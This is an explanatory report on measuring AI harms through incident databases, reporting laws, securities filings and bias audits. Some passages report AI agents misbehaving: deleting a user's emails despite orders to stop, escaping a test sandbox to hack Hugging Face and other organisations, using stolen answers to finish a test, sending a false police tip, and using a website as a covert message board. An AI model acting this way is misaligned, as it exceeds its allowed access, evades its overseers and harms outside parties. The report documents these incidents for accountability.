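Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to be recorded in incident databases, particularly when the victim speaks English, has resources and was using a consumer product that is obviously AI. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that end in a lawsuit are moderately likely to be recorded, while slow, diffuse harm to marginalised people is very unlikely to be. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English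 is not the main language. No resident can afford to sue and no journalist takes an interest, so the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

Searching public AI incident databases for discrimination will mostly turn up cases against people whom journalists already cover. If a database contains 40 cases of bias against one group and two against another, the difference may reflect press coverage more than the behaviour of AI systems.

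Even for harms that journalists cover, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match, the record is thin. Mengesha and colleagues cite the American Civil Liberties Union, which had documented ten cases in the United States by the end of 2024, about two a year in recent years. Seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police run most such searches, but nobody systematically counts theirs. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether wrongful arrests were becoming more or less common relative to the use of the technology.

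The companies that run AI systems could fill many of these gaps, because they hold the complaints, logs and bug reports. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why they rarely do. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted. Engineers need frank internal accounts of how a product hurt someone to prevent the next case, but plaintiffs' lawyers could use those accounts against the company. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might well make products safer, but it would do little to help outsiders assess them.

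### Why counts are not rates

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI systems become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists report on them more. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the OECD's data, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which rises over time for some themes and falls for others. A theme's share can fall even while the harm itself grows, if other harms grow faster or are more newsworthy.

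To separate these causes, Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For example, they consider conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They compare the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

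| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% |

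Most of the 77 entries in the OECD's monitor were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide, and only three separate cases remained once these were removed. Anyone who only counted entries would think that the problem had grown almost tenfold. Of the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were broad accounts of the problem.

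The databases were therefore almost useless for estimating the total. Few people report a bad answer from a chatbot unless something terrible follows, so Mengesha and colleagues used other sources. They first estimated the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. (ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users worldwide at the end of 2025, so that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.) Finally, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesirable responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests of its own models. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

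By this estimate, a conversation about self-harm was a little over half as likely to go badly in 2025 as in 2024. But there were three times as many of these conversations, so the number that went badly rose by about two-thirds. These results suggest that the products improved, but also that more people received harmful answers.

The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's own figures, especially for its finding that chatbots became safer per conversation. The number of users and the 0.15% determine how many conversations took place, but dividing the harmful conversations by the total largely cancels them out. This leaves an average of OpenAI's failure rates, with more weight on the months that had more users. The finding could be right, but it is close to a restatement of OpenAI's test results and so isn't independent evidence.

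The totals may also be wrong. OpenAI ran those tests on what it called "challenging" conversations, so applying the failure rates to every conversation about self-harm probably makes the totals too high. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that the 0.15% held throughout both years and that users of other chatbots behave like users of ChatGPT. Google had not published an equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026. Because ChatGPT dominates the average, a worsening problem could go unnoticed on companion apps such as Character.AI, which tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers, the group involved in most of the widely reported suicides.

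To roughly quantify their doubt, Mengesha and colleagues simulated many combinations of errors, allowing each estimate of harm to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per conversation), 9.8% for "escalating" (more exposure and more harm per conversation) and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The case for improvement is therefore only moderately strong, even on assumptions that more or less accept OpenAI's figures. The factors were rough guesses, and wider ones would have weakened the case further.

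In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar comparison for generative and frontier AI as a whole. They built an index of incidents from database entries, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of usage from user numbers, spending and computing volume. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. They found a fall with almost every combination of sources they tried.

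This is weaker evidence of improving safety than it appears. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become too ordinary to make the news, which would lower the ratio even if the systems were no safer. Some company disclosures also count banned accounts, which may represent harm prevented. Trout and colleagues call the result directional, and it does not show whether the worst incidents are getting worse.

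### Collecting what users post

Researchers can avoid some of the press's selection of incidents by collecting users' own posts. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and a problem or surprise, and included an image or a link to a conversation. Language models filtered the posts and scored the evidence in them. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

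The AI Incident Database recorded only a small fraction of these events. Most did limited or reversible damage, so few newspapers would have covered them. Posts also appear quickly, while a database entry can take weeks or months. A transcript lets a researcher see what the system wrote, whereas a news report may only describe it.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while the wider pool of posts that might have described scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More online discussion of AI can't easily explain the whole increase. But developers released several new agents during those months, and nobody knows how many tasks people gave them. The increase could come from more use, more frequent misbehaviour, or users learning to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot establish how often such behaviour occurs.

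Incidents collected from posts on X are a biased sample, because people who post about AI there are disproportionately technology professionals, and many others can't share transcripts for confidentiality reasons. Screenshots are easy to fake, although links to a conversation on the developer's own site are much harder to tamper with. It can also be hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent deceived its user or made a mistake.

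Collecting transcripts that users post reveals little about bias in decisions, because a rejected applicant has no transcript to post, unlike a user who sees an agent delete the wrong files.

### Searching for one product

An assessor looking up a product should search for more than its name. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for developers, deployers, harmed parties and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to research missing system names when updating older entries, so an old incident may be listed only under the company's name. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, relevant failures may be listed under that model, or under the employer or hospital that used it. The assessor also needs to check each company's role, because a company can appear as the victim of someone else's deepfake.

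Court records are also worth searching. Trout and colleagues used a database of AI lawsuits at George Washington University that contained 411 separate cases. One was a class action filed in California in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software. The database listed that dispute twice, so an assessor who counted search results would have counted one lawsuit as two.

A relevant result proves little about frequency, but it shows that a certain kind of failure has allegedly happened at least once, under conditions that the sources may describe. It may also lead to a court filing or a regulator's letter with much more detail. The assessor can ask the vendor which version was involved, what caused the failure, and how the vendor knows that it has fixed the problem. The last question matters because press reports of a fix often repeat a company's promise. Popchanovska and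 colleagues, who classified the responses reported after thousands of incidents, warn that their data don't show whether anyone carried those responses out.

The number of results a database returns for each product is a poor basis for comparing products, because a famous chatbot has more users and gets more press attention than an obscure competitor. An assessor could correct for the difference in use, but would usually have to rely on the vendors for the figures. The assessor could not correct for the difference in press attention.

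An empty search result is stronger evidence for some products than for others. If a fleet of driverless taxis had been killing pedestrians in a large American city, a search would almost certainly find reports of it. An empty result should barely change anyone's opinion of the résumé-screening system that the city's personnel office is considering, because unfair scores seldom become news.

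## Reports and filings required by law

Laws can uncover failures that never make the news by requiring the companies that hold the logs to report them. Such laws are recent for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. Carmakers, drug companies and listed companies have had reporting duties for longer.

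| Regime | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
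| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A state agency (in California, the Office of Emergency Services) | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | In California, an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| US crash reports for automated driving | Makers and operators of the cars | The federal road safety agency | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | Each report, with redactions |
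| US medical device reports | Device makers | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | A searchable database |
| US securities filings | Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC | Yearly and quarterly | Everything |

### What counts as reportable

The EU's two articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a guide for companies. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Industry has complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague. A company that fails to report an incident when required can be fined up to €15 million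 or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

Unlawful discrimination can breach fundamental rights, so Article 73 could require a vendor to report a biased résumé screener, which none of the three American state laws would do. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, a vendor has to report only once it knows of the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. A vendor that never compares its scores for men and women may never learn enough to have to report.

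The state laws cover far fewer events. They apply to frontier developers, which California defines as those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but applies only when a model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

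### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Arnold and Llerena are less sure. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen answers, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide this. The test was arguably not designed to elicit the behaviour, because it measured hacking skill in isolation and did not plan for an attack on a real company. The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, since the breach was far from causing mass injury.

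Whether the law required a report depends partly on facts that only a report would supply. A regulator needs logs to tell whether the agents concealed anything, but the law lets the developer withhold them if it decides that the agents concealed nothing. If California had required a report, the developer would have had to include little more than a date and a short description.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Bauer-Kahan's office said it was unclear whether any incident of the past year had been reportable, according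 to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the hack fits none of the four harms in the EU AI Act's definition well. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers all testing. That would be a large gap, because a developer's most capable models are usually the ones it is still testing.

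The AI Office gained the power to compel answers on August 2, 2026. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI had already handed over documents voluntarily, as had Anthropic, one of whose models had got into three outside organisations. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which described the matter as an investigation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests to developers concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The public has seen neither the voluntary documents nor the AI Office's reasons for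 finding them insufficient.

OpenAI's filings with the AI Office are also an incomplete list of what its agents did. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent security researchers had made that episode public, alleging that the agents looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company also did not report a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. By this account, anyone counting official reports would have found one event, while the press had found three. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly.

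### Weeks of silence

Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. They also report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

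Every fixed deadline for AI incidents in the table is shorter than a month. But those deadlines apply only to events that meet the definitions, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the American definition. No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much, because most of the delay came before detection and a limit such as 72 hours from discovery does not cover that period. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every such deadline and still report incidents months after they happen.

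### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, observes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that chose to disclose them, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to them, and share lessons with the industry. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Kara also proposes testing a *safe harbor*, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports.

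American agencies have already drafted definitions that could support such a law. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance for developers. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a *control incident* as a case where an agent does something significant without instructions and so undermines the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify under this definition without any need to argue about deception or catastrophe.

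One objection to requiring reports of near misses is that regulators might receive too many to review. Paper Notes' summary of Wei and Heim gives a ratio of about 300 near misses to each harmful event, though this estimate comes from other fields and may be far off for AI agents. At that ratio, a regulator that received ten reports of harm a year would receive 3,000 reports of near misses. The AI Office had 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they have other work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the design choices that California still faces.

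Arnold and Llerena propose reducing the reporting burden by letting companies report most events periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form, with rapid notice only for the most severe. When engineers are still containing an incident, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Aggregated reporting seems to work well for near misses, since a regulator looking for patterns needs counts by type and the ability to request the logs, not a full written account of each event. It works less well for rare events, whose value lies mostly in the details, and it is of little use to a buyer who wants to know about one product.

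Fear of lawsuits deters companies from sharing incidents voluntarily, and it applies to mandatory reports too. Hoefer notes that more useful reports are also more sensitive. The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A safe harbor would protect companies further, but could leave injured people with less evidence. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems serving both safety learning and accountability are rare. Aviation largely separates the two. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA program can avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

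Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a duty applies only when a risk assessment finds something, the easiest way to avoid it is to do a weaker assessment, so Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum standards for the assessments too.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law covers too few companies. A threshold based on computing power doesn't account for what an agent can do with its tools or where people deploy it. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang would extend the reporting duty to everyone who supplies or deploys the system. That would include the résumé vendor, which probably built its product on another company's model and has no duty under any of the state laws. Many more companies would then have to file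 reports, many of them small, so Matias and Zhang also call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

### Crash reports and Cruise

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The triggers for a report include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off or an injured pedestrian. An engineer can check these in minutes without having to decide whether the software was at fault or deceptive.

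NHTSA publishes the reports, but they don't include mileage, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from them alone. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will file more reports than one that relies on customer complaints, so NHTSA warns readers against simple comparisons. Companies can ask the agency to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, sometimes including the description of the crash.

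Even when the law requires a report, the company writes it and may leave out important facts. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first two reports to NHTSA accurately described the collision and left out the dragging, which the software caused on its own.

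Cruise had a video of the whole event. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that employees played it to officials over a poor internet connection and did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, for which it paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

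Cruise reported a clearly reportable event on time, to an agency that could draw on a century of automotive engineering. The omission was discovered because the crash happened on a public street and there was a video of it. When an AI developer reports on an agent in its own test environment, there will usually be no outside witness. This is a strong argument for Kara's proposal that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

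### Adverse events in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how much a reporting system misses. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with a fuller count, such as one from hospital records. A median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the figure was still about 95% in hospital studies of serious or severe reactions.

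A recording rate of 6% is close to the one in twenty used in the earlier example of the rule of three. If an AI vendor's failures were recorded about as often as drug reactions are, 10,000 uses with no recorded failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.5%. AI failures could be recorded more often, since software can log its own errors, or much less often, since many people never learn that an AI system was involved.

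In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers already had to report these events, but could report only those they heard about.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports filed with the FDA between 2015 and October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses, while two-thirds described hazards that could have led to harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality scan, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A test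 of the algorithm alone would have missed both kinds of problem.

These reports help show how devices fail, but they reveal little about whether a device is less accurate for some groups of patients. If a program misses tumours more often in Black patients, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and a doctor who follows the program's advice may not discover the error for years. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. The FDA designed its forms for faults in a particular device, such as a broken part, and they have no good place to report that a program's accuracy is slowly declining because the patients have changed.

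### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires registered companies to disclose *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well these disclosures match the harm AI systems have done. They combined the three public incident databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or deployed the systems involved.

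Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings by type of risk, because an annual report written before an incident can't describe it. They used language models to assign each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings' risk sections, to one of 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For each incident, they then checked whether the company's filings had mentioned that type before the incident and whether its next filing did. In one example, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk both before and after. In another, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

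Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings on both sides of the event.

| Risk type in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to who can make the company pay. A crash victim can sue a carmaker, for example, but no one person can sue over a weaker press. Discrimination falls in between, with more than half of incidents never disclosed. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of incident beforehand, and it did so afterward in only one case.

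Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The "covered" half therefore consists almost entirely of warnings that similar incidents might happen. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

The matching is reasonably reliable. Two independent coders checked 94 of the matches and agreed that the passage described the harm in 89. The undisclosed share depends on how fine the categories are. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to see how often a match would arise by chance. By chance, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms would have matched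 an earlier warning, compared with 62% and 1% in the actual data. Earlier warnings therefore matched system failures only slightly more often than random pairing would, but chance doesn't explain why they matched almost no social harms.

The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may mean only that companies have learned to list more risks. Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings, which had some connection with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies then warned about breaches whether or not they were especially exposed, and the connection weakened.

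The incidents come mostly from press reports, so they share the biases of press coverage, and five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. Private companies are missing, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so its risks will become easier to look up. Many vendors of hiring software are private and file nothing. If the city's résumé vendor is listed, its annual report may well warn that AI "could produce biased results", but a vendor can print that warning whether it has found bias or never looked for it.

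## Outside tests for bias

Developers rarely publish their own bias tests, but outsiders can sometimes run tests instead, mostly with one of two designs. In a *paired test*, the tester gives a system inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. In an *outcome study*, researchers compare how different groups fared in real past decisions.

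### Paired tests and outcome studies

Economists ran paired tests on human employers long before anyone ran them on language models. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which adapted the method to AI.

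The city's personnel office could do the same with the résumé screener it is considering. It would need access to the product and pairs of test applications that differ only in the name, but no records from the vendor. The office could then attribute any consistent difference in results within the pairs to the name. The test would miss bias that works through anything held constant. For example, if the software marks down gaps in employment and women have more of them, changing "John" to "Joan" on the same résumé would not reveal that bias.

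An outcome study would pick up the effect of those gaps, because the women in it apply with their real work histories. But it needs records of who applied, which group each person belonged to and what the system decided, and usually only the vendor and deployer hold them. It also doesn't establish the cause of a disparity. If the software forwards fewer women, it may be penalising employment gaps, or fewer of the women may have had a required licence. To count errors, researchers also need to know the right decision, which they seldom do in hiring because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

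### Measuring a gap

The standard measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions. In the earlier example, 200 men and 200 women applied for a job, and 60 of each were well qualified. The software forwarded 60 men and 60 women, but its decisions about the women were much less accurate.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants forwarded | 30% | 30% |
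| False negative rate: share of qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants forwarded | 4% | 21% |
| Share of forwarded applicants who are qualified | 90% | 50% |

If the last figure is equal across groups, the system has *predictive parity*. *Calibration* is the equivalent for a system that gives scores. It means that the same share of people with a given score turn out to be qualified in every group.

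New York City requires employers to publish the impact ratio for automated hiring tools. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. It uses only the first row, and here it is 1, meaning the selection rates are equal. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The rule doesn't account for chance. Suppose an employer's software selects 12 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. The impact ratio is 12% ÷ 20% = 0.6, well below the threshold. If the software selected both groups at the combined rate of 16%, the difference between two groups of 100 would have a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 × 2/100), or about 5.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.54 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 12% of the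 time (p ≈ 0.12), which is too often to conclude much from this gap.

With the same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the ratio is still 0.6, but the gap is 4.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in a million times. A study needs roughly 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% threshold.

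A system can also pass the four-fifths rule despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. For example, selection rates of 17% and 20% in two groups of 10,000 applicants each give a ratio of 0.85. The rule is particularly lenient where most people succeed. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects applicants from the second group five times as often.

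### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Outsiders can measure error rates without company records by building a set of cases with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades* for software that classifies faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin type label for each person. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

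Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the photographs, accounted for at least 61% of the errors. African parliaments tended to publish poorer pictures, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the image quality was consistent. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women.

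Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing*. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
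| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | unknown | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their gaps had shrunk. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether the named companies improved more than those two. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that it mattered. IBM also announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

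The improvements may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task they had been publicly audited on, and suggested that companies may fix only what auditors test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the algorithm. A company that cites a good result on a famous audit should therefore have to show results on a related task it could not prepare for.

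### COMPAS and incompatible kinds of fairness

The best-known outcome study of an algorithm concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) investigated it for the news organisation ProPublica in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

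The software was right about equally often for both races, 59% of the time for White defendants and 63% for Black defendants. It made different mistakes, though. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk and 23% of White defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. (A "positive" here is a prediction of crime, so a false positive harms the person, whereas in hiring a false positive benefits them.)

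In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. It argued that the software had predictive parity, meaning that a high rating indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. ProPublica had also found that about 60% of the defendants rated as higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or White. The two sides agreed on the main numbers but disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

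The software could not have satisfied both sides, because the *base rates* differed, with a larger share of Black defendants in the data having a new arrest. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. The software flags 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In group A it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. The 200 are 40% of the 500 who would not have reoffended.
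- In group B it flags 300 people, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. The 120 are only 17% of the 700 who would not have reoffended.

In general, if b is the base rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the false negative rate, then

false positive rate = (1 − FNR) × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v.

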